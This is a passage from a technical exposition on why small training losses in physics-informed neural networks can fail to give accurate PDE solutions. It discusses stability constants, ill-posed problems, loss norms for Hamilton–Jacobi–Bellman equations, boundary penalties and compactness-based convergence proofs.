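For the error, expand (1 − tanh(px))² into 1 − 2 tanh(px) + tanh²(px). The middle term integrates to zero because tanh is odd, and tanh² equals 1 − sech², so

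∫₋₁¹ (1 − tanh(px))² dx = 4 − (2/p) tanh(p).

As p grows, the L² error tends to 2, the error of a function that is −1 on the whole left half. Increasing p from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the residual norm from 0.021 to 0.00066, while the error moves from 1.9995 to slightly closer to 2. The ratio of error to residual norm grows like 3√p, so no constant C can bound the error by C times the residual norm for every p.

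Because the derivative drops out of the equation at x = 0, the equation does not link the left half of the domain to the right. If jumps were allowed, the step from −1 to 1 would be a second solution, and the candidates tanh(px) approach it. Measuring the residual in the uniform norm would exclude this sequence, whose largest residual stays near 0.45, but a function that climbs more gradually towards the centre can have a small residual even in that norm and still have a large error.

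Doumèche and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of coercivity. A loss is coercive if it grows large whenever the function's Sobolev norm does. Here, the integral of the squared derivative grows like 4p/3 while the loss falls towards zero. Limiting how steep the allowed functions can be would rule out this sequence, and assuming a compact class imposes such a limit.

They add that most equations to which people apply PINNs are not coercive. Such an equation can still be stable. Take the convection equation with a starting profile of zero, so that the solution is zero, and the candidate sin(k(x − βt)), where k is a whole number. The candidate has zero residual, and its initial mismatch has a mean square of 1/2 for every k. Its derivatives grow with k while the loss stays the same, so the loss is not coercive. But convection transports the initial mismatch without amplifying it, so the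 mean squared error is also 1/2 and the loss still controls it.

### Estimates with enormous constants

Some equations have a unique solution and a valid stability estimate, but the constant in the estimate is too large for the estimate to be useful. Resonance is the simplest cause. A weak force produces a strong response when it drives an object near its natural frequency. The residual acts as the force in the equation for the error, so a small residual can produce a large error.

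*Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives an example with the equation −u″ − π²u + δu = f on [0, 1], with u = 0 at both ends and δ = 10⁻⁸. Since −u″ equals π²u for the function sin(πx), adding that function to a candidate changes the left-hand side by only δ·sin(πx). If the true solution is sin(2πx), the candidate sin(2πx) + sin(πx) has a relative residual below 10⁻⁹ but a relative error of 100 per cent. The problem is well-posed for every positive δ, but its stability constant is 1/δ.

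This sensitivity is a property of the physical system. *StablePDENet* (2026), which concerns networks that predict solutions from input data, warns against making them robust by penalising every change in their output. Near resonance, at low viscosity or at high frequency, small changes in the input have large physical effects, and a network that did not reproduce them would be wrong.

A low-viscosity flow gives a far larger constant than 1/δ. Lee (2026), in *When and why can integral constraints improve the accuracy of physics-informed neural networks?*, studies the steady Burgers equation

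−εu″ + u·u′ = 0 for x between −1 and 1, with u(−1) = 1 and u(1) = −1,

where ε is the viscosity. The solution is close to 1 on the left and close to −1 on the right. In between, at x = 0, it drops through a steep layer whose width is comparable to ε. Lee proves that the squared error is at most a fixed multiple of ε·e^(2/ε) times the loss (here the integral of the squared residual), and that this dependence on ε cannot be improved.

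The exponential arises because the boundary values only weakly fix the layer's position. Since x does not appear explicitly in the equation, a copy of the solution shifted sideways satisfies it exactly, and only the boundary values rule the copy out. But the solution is almost flat at the ends, where its slope is about (2/ε)e^(−1/ε) in size. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.0009, compared with 5 in the middle of the layer. A small shift s therefore changes the boundary values by only about s times the slope at the ends, and a residual of similar size is enough to restore them. Conversely, a residual norm ρ allows a shift of order ε·e^(1/ε)·ρ. The squared error of a small shift is of order s²/ε, which gives ε·e^(2/ε)·ρ².

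The factor ε·e^(2/ε) is about 49 million at ε = 0.1 and about 7 × 10⁸⁴ at ε = 0.01. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this factor, but at ε = 0.1 Lee's worst-case construction gives a ratio of squared error to loss of about 3.3 million, so the error can be about 1,800 times the residual norm.

Both quantities in that construction are tiny, even though their ratio is large. Lee therefore builds another candidate by shifting the layer a quarter of a unit to the right and correcting the values near the ends. For small ε its error is at least 1/2, while its loss shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−3/(2ε)). At ε = 0.1, a shift of this size changes the right boundary value by 0.001 and the left one by less than 0.0001, yet the L² error is about half the norm of the solution. At ε = 0.01 the exponential is below 10⁻⁶⁵. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are far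 larger than a residual that small, so in practice one cannot use the loss to tell the shifted layer from the correct one.

### What an integral constraint changes

Lee's remedy is to add a constraint that follows from the equation but that the residual enforces only weakly. For the Burgers problem, the constraint is that u integrates to zero. This follows because the equation can be written as u = εu″/u′, and the right side is ε times the derivative of log|u′|. The integral of u is then ε times the logarithm of the ratio of the slopes at the two ends. Those slopes are equal, because −εu′ + u²/2 is constant and u² is 1 at both ends, so the logarithm is zero.

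The new loss includes the square of the candidate's integral. Shifting the layer by s changes the integral by at least |s| at any viscosity, so a displaced layer now has a noticeable loss. The squared error is at most a constant times the smaller of L/ε and √L, where L is the new loss. This bound has no exponential factor. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 10 instead of 49 million, although each is also multiplied by its own unspecified constant.

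Lee treats three other equations in the same way:

- In −u″ + ε(u + u³) = f, with zero slope at both ends, adding a constant to the solution barely changes the residual when ε is small. The constraint fixes the integral of u + u³.
- In a near-resonant Helmholtz equation, a multiple of sin(2πx) can persist as an error. The constraint fixes the size of that wave.
- In a reaction–diffusion equation, the spatial average of the error grows like e^(λt), as in u′ = a·u. The constraint fixes the average at each time.

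Lee trained five pairs of networks for each setting, with the same starting weights within each pair, and computed losses and errors at points not used in training. In the mildest settings (ε = 1, or a final time of 4), both losses gave mean relative errors of at most six parts per million. The table lists the means for the most sensitive settings.

| Equation and setting | Loss, standard | Error, standard | Loss, with constraint | Error, with constraint |
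|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset, ε = 0.001 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00020% |
| Helmholtz, ε = 0.001 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53% | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0011% |
| Burgers, ε = 0.01 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00043% |
| Reaction–diffusion, final time 16 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.2% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0025% |

These networks were trained rather than constructed, and their errors have the predicted shapes. With the standard loss, one network for the first equation underestimated the true solution by nearly the same amount everywhere, and one for the Burgers problem placed the layer slightly too far to the left. Lee computed the losses at fresh points, so overfitting cannot explain the errors. This is clear evidence that the second step can fail in ordinary training even when the first holds.

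The Burgers networks were far from the worst case. The largest recorded ratio of squared error to loss at ε = 0.01 was 3.4 million, and an error of 8.5 per cent corresponds to a shift of only about 0.015. The starting point may have helped, because Lee writes the candidate as −x plus a correction that vanishes at the ends, and −x already crosses zero in the right place.

The same mechanism may affect models in engineering. Lee cites earlier work in which PINNs trained on a standard model of lithium-ion batteries made inaccurate predictions even after reaching a small loss. Adding integral constraints improved the predictions. One of the battery equations has the same form as the constant-offset problem, apart from a reaction term that varies in space and a nonzero current at one end.

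Multiplying the whole loss by a large number, such as 1/ε², does not have the same effect as the constraint, because it scales every error's contribution equally and leaves the best candidate unchanged. The constraint works because it targets the one component to which the residual is insensitive. For each equation, someone therefore has to identify that component and calculate its correct value separately.

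The sensitivity does not disappear either. In the constant-offset problem, the correct value of the constrained integral is (1/ε)∫f. Lee's tests use an exact formula for f. If f came from measurements with an average error of 0.001 and ε were also 0.001, the network would match a target that was wrong by 1.

### Ill-posed problems

In the Burgers problem the constant is finite for each positive viscosity, but for some problems it is infinite. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it fails any of these conditions. The classical example is running the heat equation backwards, which means inferring the temperature of a wire at time zero from measurements at a final time T.

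Let the wire run from 0 to π with its ends at zero temperature. The function

c·e^(−k²t)·sin(kx), for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

satisfies the heat equation and the end conditions exactly. Adding it to the true solution therefore leaves the residual at zero. The initial temperature changes by a wave of height c, but by time T the wave has shrunk to c·e^(−k²T). With T = 1, c = 1 and k = 10, the mismatch at the final time is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A larger k makes it smaller still, so no finite constant can bound the initial error by the final mismatch. The solution is unique, but it does not depend continuously on the measurements.

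Diffusion has destroyed the information about the initial temperature, and a better training method cannot recover it. *The efficacy and generalizability of conditional GANs for posterior inference* (2022) calls the two-dimensional version of this problem severely ill-posed for that reason. It instead treats the task as statistical inference and trains a network on examples drawn from an assumed distribution of initial temperatures.

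Knowing something about the solution in advance can make it possible to bound the error again. Suppose that the initial error is a single wave whose slope is at most 1, so its amplitude c is at most 1/k. If the final mismatch is at most 10⁻⁶, the largest possible initial error is 1/4, which occurs at k = 4. Reducing the mismatch by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹², lowers the largest possible error only to 1/6.

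Such estimates are called conditional because they hold only for functions that meet an extra requirement on size or smoothness. De Ryck and Mishra give one for Poisson's equation when the boundary values are missing and the solution has been measured only in part of the domain. The error is at most a constant times |log ρ|^(−τ), where ρ is the combined size of the residual and the data mismatch, and τ lies between 0 and 1. Reducing ρ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers this bound by less than half.

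Better-placed measurements can greatly improve the error bound. In *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, Mishra and Molinaro (2020) consider the heat equation when the initial temperature is unknown but measurements are available in part of the domain throughout the time interval. An older theorem by Imanuvilov bounds the error from any chosen later time onwards by a constant times the residual and data mismatch, with no logarithm.

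## The norm in which the loss is measured

Suppose a candidate solution's residual is 1 on a ball of radius 0.1 in eight-dimensional space and zero everywhere else. The ball's volume is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the residual's L² norm is about 0.0002, while its uniform norm is 1. A loss based on the L² norm would therefore be small and one based on the uniform norm would be large. For some equations, this candidate is inaccurate despite its small L² loss.

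The Lᵖ norms lie between these two. The Lᵖ norm of a function is the p-th root of the integral of its absolute value raised to the power p, so a larger p gives more weight to the places where the function is largest. The residual on the ball has an Lᵖ norm of 0.014 when p = 4, 0.12 when p = 8 and 0.35 when p = 16, and the norm approaches 1 as p grows. The choice of norm matters much less in one dimension, because a residual of 1 on an interval of the same radius has an L² norm of 0.45.

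### An equation from optimal control

Imagine steering an object that random gusts keep pushing off course. Its state x has n coordinates. At each moment the controller chooses a velocity m and pays |m|²/4 per unit of time, and at the final time T pays a further cost g(x) that depends on where the object ends up. The value function u(x, t) is the lowest expected cost still to come for an object at x at time t. It satisfies

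∂u/∂t + Δu − |∇u|² = 0, with u(x, T) = g(x).

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in the n coordinates and accounts for the gusts. The term |∇u|² comes from choosing the best velocity, m = −2∇u. The equation is a case of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. The controller steers by the gradient of u, so errors in the gradient matter as much as errors in the value. There are often too many coordinates for a grid, so people use neural networks instead.

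Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied the stability of a class of HJB equations that includes this one. Their Theorem 4.3 establishes stability when the loss measures the residual and the terminal mismatch in Lᵖ norms with large enough exponents, and the required exponents grow with n. Their Theorem 4.4 states that, for the equation above and any p up to n/4, some smooth candidates satisfy the terminal condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small Lᵖ residual norm, yet lie arbitrarily far from the true solution. The mean-squared loss has p = 2, so a small loss does not guarantee an accurate solution to this equation when n is 8 or more.

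A small residual in the uniform norm guarantees a small error in the solution. If a candidate's residual never exceeds r, the candidate is the exact value function of a control problem whose running cost differs from the original by at most r. Each strategy's total cost then differs by at most rT between the two problems, so the lowest total cost also differs by at most rT. A small L² norm gives no such guarantee, because the residual can still be large in a small region and the controller can steer the system there.

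For example, suppose n = 8 and T = 1, and the controller receives an extra reward of 50/a² per unit of time while the object is inside a ball of radius a. The value function of this altered problem meets the original terminal condition, so we can treat it as a candidate solution to the original problem. Its residual has size 50/a² inside the ball and is zero outside. The best strategy is to go to the ball and steer back whenever the gusts push the object out, which gives a net reward of about 20/a² per unit of time after subtracting the penalty for steering. With a = 0.01, the L² norm of the residual is about 0.01, but the candidate is wrong by nearly 200,000 at the start. Halving a divides the residual norm by four and multiplies the error by four. The uniform norm of the residual is 500,000 when a = 0.01, so checking the maximum residual would rule out this candidate.

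In n dimensions, with a large enough reward, the Lᵖ norm of such a residual is proportional to a^(n/p − 2), which shrinks with a whenever p is below n/2. The mean-squared loss therefore fails from n = 5, a lower dimension than the theorem gives. The example also supports the theorem better than its published proof does, because Wang and colleagues use a gentler spike there, c·|x|^(−0.7) with a small c. An extra running cost of that form raises the optimal total by at most a fixed multiple of c, so it cannot produce a large error.

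### Training on the worst points

The remedy in the same paper is to train on the points where the residual is largest. Each training step starts from 100 random points in the domain and 100 at the final time (50 of each for the largest problem). An inner loop then moves every point 20 times, each time shifting every coordinate by 0.05 in whichever direction increases the squared residual. The optimiser then updates the network using the mean squared residual at the moved points. Machine learning researchers call this kind of scheme adversarial training.

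Wang and colleagues tested it on the equation above with T = 1 and g(x) = ln((1 + |x|²)/2), for which a formula gives the solution. They compared it with ordinary training and with three variants that change the sampling, the weights or the order of training but keep the mean-square loss. The table gives relative errors, first for the value alone and then for the value and gradient together.

| Method | Value, n = 100 | With gradient, n = 100 | Value, n = 250 | With gradient, n = 250 |
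|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Best of the three variants | 3.05% | 9.53% | 6.72% | 17.52% |
| Worst-point training | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

The improvement is large, but it is less clear that the norm explains it. During ordinary training in 100 dimensions, the L² loss fell from 0.098 after 1,000 steps to 0.041 after 5,000, and the value error fell from 6.2 to 3.5 per cent. The paper interprets this as successful optimisation of an unstable equation. But a loss of 0.041 is not close to zero, and the error fell slightly faster than the square root of the loss, as it might for a stable equation.

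The sampling may also have played a part. The random training points came from a standard normal distribution, and in 100 dimensions nearly all such points lie about 10 units from the origin. The test points were uniform in the unit cube, about 5.8 units from the origin, so ordinary training almost never included points like these. The inner loop can move a point by up to 10 units, so it may have helped partly by reaching regions that the random draws missed.

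Minimising an Lᵖ loss directly, without the search, gave larger errors as p increased: 2.4 per cent for p = 4, 54 per cent for p = 8 and 113 per cent for p = 16. With a high power, a few points dominate the loss, so an estimate from random points is extremely noisy. The search is also sensitive to its settings. When each of its 20 moves had size 0.2 instead of 0.05, the error rose from 0.27 to 8.8 per cent, which is worse than ordinary training.

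The method is also slow, because each inner step that moves the points requires the gradient of the residual at every point. The table compares methods at equal numbers of training steps, so it does not account for this extra computation. *Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) reduces the computation by evaluating only a random subset of the derivative terms at each step. It uses 100 dimensions to update the network and 10 to move the points.

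The inner search may not find the true maximum. It climbs from random starting points and stops after a fixed number of moves, so at best it finds local peaks. The residual on the small ball at the start of this section is flat outside the ball, so the search would miss the ball unless a starting point landed inside it. A trained network is smoother, but a narrow peak can still be hard to find. The largest residual found is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum, and the guarantee requires an upper bound. In the 100-dimensional run, the worst-point loss ended at 0.71. Even if that were the true maximum, it would guarantee only an error below about 0.7, while the actual error was around 0.01 and the solution's typical values are between 3 and 5.

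Later methods mostly relax the search for the largest residual. *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) points out that exact maximisation puts all the weight on a single worst point. *PINN Balls* (2025) instead learns a probability density for drawing the collocation points, with a term that stops the density from collapsing onto one point. The resulting loss is an average weighted towards large residuals, so the argument for the uniform norm does not automatically apply to it. *KP-PINNs* (2025) keeps Wang and colleagues' definition of stability and proves stability theorems for elliptic and HJB equations under its own loss.

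*Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025) avoids training on the nonlinear equation. It fixes a strategy, trains a network on the linear equation for that strategy's cost, improves the strategy and repeats. With the same network and budget, this was more reliable than minimising the HJB residual directly, and the advantage grew on harder problems. The error analysis assumes a bound on the Lᵖ norm of the residual with p larger than the dimension, and the paper acknowledges that the loss at sample points does not provide this bound.

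### When a stronger norm does not help

Without the gusts, the equation loses its second derivatives, and a stronger norm may no longer separate right from wrong. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, study a chase in which the pursuer moves at speed 1.2 and the evader at speed 1. In the simplest version both move on a circle of length 2. The value V is the time until capture, or the time left on the clock if that is shorter. With τ for the time left and x for the position of the evader relative to the pursuer, it satisfies

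∂V/∂τ = 1 − 0.2·|∇V|.

If we wrongly assume that the evader is also caught at an extra point x₀, the value V drops to zero there in a V-shaped valley. The slope on both sides has the size the equation requires, so this false solution satisfies the equation everywhere except at the kinks, where V has no derivative. A standard network converged to solutions with such false valleys in all 30 runs, ten each on the circle and on its two- and four-dimensional analogues.

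A smooth network cannot have a kink, so it rounds off the valley. At the bottom its slope is zero and its residual is about 1, but only on a thin strip. On the circle, a strip 0.0001 wide adds at most 0.01 to the L² norm at any one time, while the uniform norm includes the full 1. Worst-point training would therefore penalise the valley, but it would penalise a smooth approximation of the true solution just as heavily. The true solution also has a kink, a sharp peak directly opposite the pursuer when enough time is left, and a smooth network that rounds off this peak has a residual of about 1 there too.

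Jimenez and colleagues kept the mean-squared residual but changed the network by adding the distance between the players as an input. The network then found the right solution in all 30 runs. The distance already has a peak opposite the pursuer, so the network does not have to produce one itself. They also propose a check that needs no exact solution. In this problem all the kinks of the true solution are peaks, so V(y + h) − 2V(y) + V(y − h) is at most a constant times |h|² for small shifts h. Across a valley it is roughly proportional to |h|, which is much larger. The check identified the false solutions in their experiments.

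### Errors on the boundary

The boundary mismatch must also be measured in some norm, and the usual loss takes its mean square. For example, a candidate solution to Poisson's equation on the unit disk may differ from the true solution by a·rᵏ·sin(kθ), where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle. The candidate's residual is zero because this difference satisfies Laplace's equation. On the boundary, the difference is a·sin(kθ), and its L² norm is a√π for every k. The L² norm of its gradient over the disk is a√(πk), which grows with k even though the loss stays the same.

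For a = 0.01 and k = 10,000, the boundary mismatch is 0.018 and the gradient error is 1.8, a hundred times larger. The values of u are still accurate, with an L² error of about 0.0001 over the disk. But if u is a temperature, the heat flow through the edge depends on the slope there, which is wrong by up to ak = 100. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce 10,000 waves around the edge, but even 100 waves of the same height would make the slope wrong by up to 1.

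Fractional Sobolev norms describe exactly how much the boundary penalty controls. The Hˢ norm includes derivatives up to order s. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its size by about k, so its Hˢ norm is about kˢ times its L² norm, even for fractional s. Inside the disk, the L² norm of the error is about a√(π/(2k)). Multiplying by k^(1/2) gives a√(π/2), which does not depend on k. The H^(1/2) norm of the error is therefore comparable to the boundary mismatch at every frequency, while the Hˢ norm of the error grows with k for any s above 1/2.

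*Notes on Exact Boundary Values in Residual Minimisation* (Müller and Zeinhofer, 2021) proves that this is the general limit for Poisson's equation on smooth domains. With an L² boundary penalty, a constant times the square root of the loss bounds the Hˢ error if and only if s is at most 1/2. A larger weight on the penalty does not raise this limit. The error is even worse for second derivatives than for the gradient. *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes a = 1/k in the example above, so that the loss is 1/(2k²), and shows that the H² error tends to infinity as the loss tends to zero. At k = 10,000, the loss is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the H² error is more than 100.

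In principle, the loss could penalise the boundary mismatch in the H^(3/2) norm, which would control the H² error. On a circle this only requires weighting each frequency, but on a general boundary fractional norms are hard to compute, and Müller and Zeinhofer consider the idea impractical.

### Building the boundary values into the network

The more practical solution is to leave the network no boundary error to make. Lagaris and colleagues did this for an initial condition with their candidate 1 + t·N(t). For a domain with boundary values g, the candidate is

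g + ρ·N,

where N is the network, g also needs an extension to the interior, and ρ is a fixed function that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. The candidate has the right boundary values whatever the parameters of N, so a wave along the edge is impossible and the loss needs only the residual term.

Müller and Zeinhofer show that for Poisson's equation the H² error is then at most a constant times the L² norm of the residual. On the unit disk the constant is at most √2, so a residual norm of 0.001 over the whole disk guarantees a combined error of at most 0.0015 in the values, slopes and second derivatives. They prove a similar bound for the heat equation when the candidate satisfies both the initial and the boundary conditions exactly.

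The function ρ should behave like the distance to the boundary, rising from zero with a positive slope. For example, (1 − r²)/4 solves Δu = −1 on the unit disk with zero boundary values. With ρ = 1 − r², the network only has to output the constant 1/4. With ρ = (1 − r²)^(3/2), it would have to output 1/(4√(1 − r²)), which is infinite at the edge. With ρ = √(1 − r²), the network's target is √(1 − r²)/4, which is finite but infinitely steep at the edge. Tepakbong and colleagues tested powers of 3/2 and 1/2 on problems of this type. They found that a badly chosen ρ can make the solution substantially worse, even though the boundary values are exact. The ordinary boundary penalty also did significantly worse than a well-chosen ρ.

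If the domain is the set where some smooth function φ is positive, and the gradient of φ is nonzero on the boundary, one can use φ as ρ. Complicated shapes may have no convenient formula, so some researchers train separate networks to approximate ρ and the extension of g. The boundary values are then only as accurate as those approximations, and the H² bound no longer strictly applies.

The ordinary boundary penalty can still control the gradient if something else limits how rough the candidate is. Müller and Zeinhofer note that the H¹ error is at most a constant times the product of the H^(1/2) error to the power 2/3 and the H² error to the power 1/3. The loss controls the first factor but not the second. In the example with 10,000 waves and a = 0.01, the L² norm of the error's second derivatives is about 25,000. If training kept that norm to at most 10, a wave of that frequency could be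 no higher than 0.000004.

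## Compactness: how limiting the functions allowed yields convergence

Many of the failures so far involve functions that grow steeper without limit. The function fₙ climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, and the candidates tanh(px) approach a jump as p increases. Mukherjee and colleagues rule out such sequences by requiring the functions to lie in a relatively compact set, where every sequence has a subsequence that converges in the chosen norm.

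A bounded sequence of points in a plane always has a convergent subsequence, because infinitely many points in a box must cluster somewhere. This can fail for functions. The functions sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx), … all lie between −1 and 1, but any two of them are exactly 1 apart in the L² norm on the interval from 0 to 1, so no subsequence converges in that norm.

If functions on the same interval share a bound on their values and a limit on their steepness, every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges in the uniform norm. Suppose that every function lies between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 10, and that we round its values at 1,001 points spaced 0.001 apart to the nearest hundredth. Each point allows 201 rounded values, so the number of possible lists of values is finite. In an infinite sequence of functions, infinitely many must therefore share the same list.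 Any two of these differ by at most 0.01 at the points. Each function changes by at most 0.005 between any position and the nearest point, so the two differ by at most 0.02 everywhere. Repeating the selection among these functions, with finer grids and finer rounding, produces the convergent subsequence.

This argument is the main half of the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which dates from the late nineteenth century. By that theorem, a class of continuous functions on a closed, bounded domain is relatively compact in the uniform norm exactly when the values at each point stay bounded and the class is equicontinuous. Equicontinuity means that for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ, the same for all the functions, over which none of them changes by more than ε. A shared slope limit L guarantees this with δ = ε/L, but a class can be equicontinuous without one. The functions √(x + 1/n) have slope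 √n/2 at x = 0, which grows without limit as n increases, yet none of them changes by more than √δ over a distance δ.

If the functions' slopes share a bound and the domain is connected, bounding their values at one point also bounds them at every other point. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at 1 and has a slope between −10 and 10 must stay between −9 and 11.

Whether a class is relatively compact depends on the norm. In the uniform norm, no subsequence of the functions tanh(px) with p = 1, 2, 3, … converges, because the limit would have a jump. In the L² norm, the functions converge to the step that acts as a second solution of x·u′ = 0, so compactness in L² does not ensure that a small training loss gives an accurate solution of that equation.

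### From a vanishing residual to the solution

Proposition 1 of Mukherjee and colleagues concerns the second step, from residual norm to solution error. Let E(f) be the residual norm of f. Suppose that the equation has exactly one solution g and that E depends continuously on f, so that E(fₙ) tends to E(f) whenever fₙ tends to f. If the functions f₁, f₂, … form a relatively compact set and E(fₙ) tends to zero, then fₙ converges to g. The proof is short:

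1. Suppose fₙ did not converge to g. Then for some distance d > 0, infinitely many of the functions would be at least d away from g.
2. By relative compactness, a subsequence of these functions converges to some function f, which is also at least d away from g.
3. Along the subsequence the residual norms tend to zero. By continuity they also tend to E(f), so E(f) = 0 and f solves the equation.
4. But g is the only solution, so f = g, which contradicts step 2.

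The compactness argument requires the solution to be unique. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a class containing just two solutions is finite, and therefore compact, but a sequence that alternates between them has zero residual and does not converge.

The converse also holds, because a convergent sequence is always relatively compact. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore call compactness both necessary and sufficient. But only the particular sequence needs to be relatively compact, not the whole hypothesis class. If the equation has a stability estimate, a sequence from any class converges when its residual norm goes to zero. Proposition 1 helps with the second step only when no stability estimate is available, as with x·u′ = 0.

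The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov used this idea in 1943 to study inverse problems, where one reconstructs a cause from its measured effect. His lemma states that a continuous one-to-one map on a compact set has a continuous inverse. Here, the map takes a function to its residual, and the inverse takes a residual back to the function that produced it. If the inverse is continuous at zero, functions with small residuals are close to the solution. The inverse may be discontinuous when all functions are allowed, as it is for the heat equation run backwards, but restricting the functions to a compact set makes it continuous. Proposition 1 assumes slightly less than Tikhonov's lemma, since it requires uniqueness only where the residual is zero. For a linear equation, the two conditions are equivalent.

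### From sample points to the whole domain

Proposition 1 assumes that the residual norm over the whole domain tends to zero, while training measures the residual only at collocation points. Theorem 1 of the same paper covers both steps at once. Its training error for a function f at the first n points of a sequence a₁, a₂, … is

maxₖ |R(aₖ)| + max(0, L(f) − L_max) + |f(x₀) − y₀|,

where R is the residual of f and L(f) is any computable upper bound on the steepness of f. The sequence of points must eventually come arbitrarily close to every location in the domain.

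The added terms make the candidates relatively compact. The middle term is zero while L(f) stays within the chosen limit L_max, and beyond the limit it grows with the excess. The last term ties the function to the value y₀ at one point x₀, so that the class cannot drift off to infinity. In the running example the initial condition already does this, with x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 1. (In general y₀ must be the true solution's value at x₀, because otherwise the training error cannot vanish. For compactness alone, any bound on f(x₀) would do.)

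Suppose the training error tends to zero. The added terms stay bounded, so by Arzelà–Ascoli the candidates are relatively compact. If the residual depends continuously on the function and on the location, the residuals of all the candidates are equicontinuous. So for any tolerance ε, there is one distance δ over which no candidate's residual changes by more than ε. Once every location is within δ of a collocation point, the residual anywhere is at most ε larger than the largest residual at the collocation points. The residual therefore tends to zero over the whole domain, and Proposition 1 gives convergence to the solution. The same proof works with the sum of the p-th powers of the residuals in place of the maximum, because that sum is at least as large as its largest term.

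Most people train on the mean of the squared residuals, which can be small even when the residual is large in a region with few collocation points. Suppose that the points come close to every location in an interval as n grows, but only about √n of the first n points fall in the right half. A residual of 1 throughout the right half then adds only about 1/√n to the mean, which tends to zero. Theorem 2, which covers the mean-squared loss, prevents this with an extra condition on the fill distance, the largest distance from any location to its nearest collocation point. The condition is that n times the volume of a ball with that radius stays bounded.

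Evenly spaced grids meet this condition, but independent random points do not. Among n uniform random points on the unit interval, the largest gap is typically about (ln n)/n, not 1/n, so the product grows like ln n. This counts against the view of Mukherjee and colleagues, who suspect that the condition usually holds and write that a dense set violating it is hard to contrive.

Theorem 3 covers random points. It assumes that every region of the domain has a positive chance of receiving a point and that the candidates lie in a compact set. If the mean residual at the points tends to zero in probability, the candidates converge to the solution. The usual law of large numbers doesn't apply here, because it concerns a function fixed before the points are drawn, and the network is trained to have a small residual at those points.

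Compactness avoids this problem because every function in the class is close to one of a finite list of N functions. For a single function on the list, the probability that its mean squared residual at n random points differs from the mean over the domain by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²/M²), where M is the largest squared residual possible in the class. The probability that this happens for at least one function on the list is at most N times as large, which still tends to zero as n grows. The sample mean is therefore accurate for every function in the class at once, including whichever network the optimiser picks. In the limit, the training points give an accurate estimate of that network's mean squared residual, as fresh test points would.

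### Derivatives need a stronger norm

Theorem 1 is about continuous functions in the uniform norm, and it assumes that the residual depends continuously on the function in that norm. Differentiation is not continuous in that norm. For example, sin(kx)/k shrinks to zero as k grows, but its derivative, cos(kx), keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

In an earlier counterexample, the equation was u′ = 0 with u(0) = 0, and the candidate ûₙ had slope fₙ(t) at each t. This slope never exceeds 1. With L_max = 1, x₀ = 0, y₀ = 0, and n restricted to powers of two so that each grid contains the previous one, all three terms of the training error are exactly zero for every n. The candidates converge, as Arzelà–Ascoli guarantees for a subsequence, but to the function t rather than the solution 0.

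The example does not contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem's continuity assumption excludes it. But taken literally, that assumption also excludes every equation that contains a derivative.

Measuring derivatives along with the function fixes this problem. For an equation of order k, the class must be relatively compact in the norm given by the largest absolute value of the function and its derivatives up to order k. If the equation has continuous coefficients, its residual depends continuously on the function in this norm, and the proofs hold unchanged. By Arzelà–Ascoli, applied to each derivative, the limit on steepness must also apply to the k-th derivatives. In the counterexample, the first derivative of ûₙ is fₙ, whose slope reaches 2ⁿ, so this limit excludes the sequence.

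Mukherjee and colleagues come close to this repair but do not state it in their theorems. Their initial value example uses a norm that includes the first derivative, and in their case studies they assert continuity of the residual only for functions with one or two continuous derivatives. But their added term limits only the steepness of f itself. An appendix does bound the steepness of the first derivatives for networks whose activation is max(0, t)², which would be enough for a first-order equation. But the second derivative of this activation jumps from 0 to 2 at t = 0, so these networks generally lack continuous second derivatives, and the bound does not help with the heat, wave or Poisson equations.

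The paper also lists alternatives to the steepness term, and one of them does not work. It compares the change in f over a distance δ with a chosen function ω(δ) as δ shrinks to zero, and penalises f only if the ratio stays above 1. With ω(δ) = √δ, every smooth function has zero penalty, because over small distances its change is proportional to δ, which is much smaller than √δ. This includes all the functions sin(kx), although the set of these functions is not relatively compact. The sketched proof does not account for the fact that how small δ must be depends on the function.

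### Choosing the limit

If L_max is smaller than the steepness of the true solution, the training error cannot tend to zero. For example, the solution e^(−t) has slope −1 at t = 0. With L_max = 0.5, any sequence whose training error tended to zero would converge to a function whose slopes are at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the limit could not be e^(−t). Theorem 1 still holds, but only vacuously, in the same sense that constant functions "soundly approximate" e^(−t).

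The proof uses only the fact that the steepness term stays bounded, so the conclusion still follows if the residual vanishes and the steepness stays below some unspecified limit. Nobody has to guess L_max in advance.

For some equations, no limit is suitable. In the chase between a pursuer and an evader, the slope of the value V in space never exceeds 5, either for the true solution or for the false ones with an extra valley, so limiting that slope excludes neither. Limiting how fast the gradient changes would exclude the false solutions because of their valley, but it would also exclude the true solution because of its peak.

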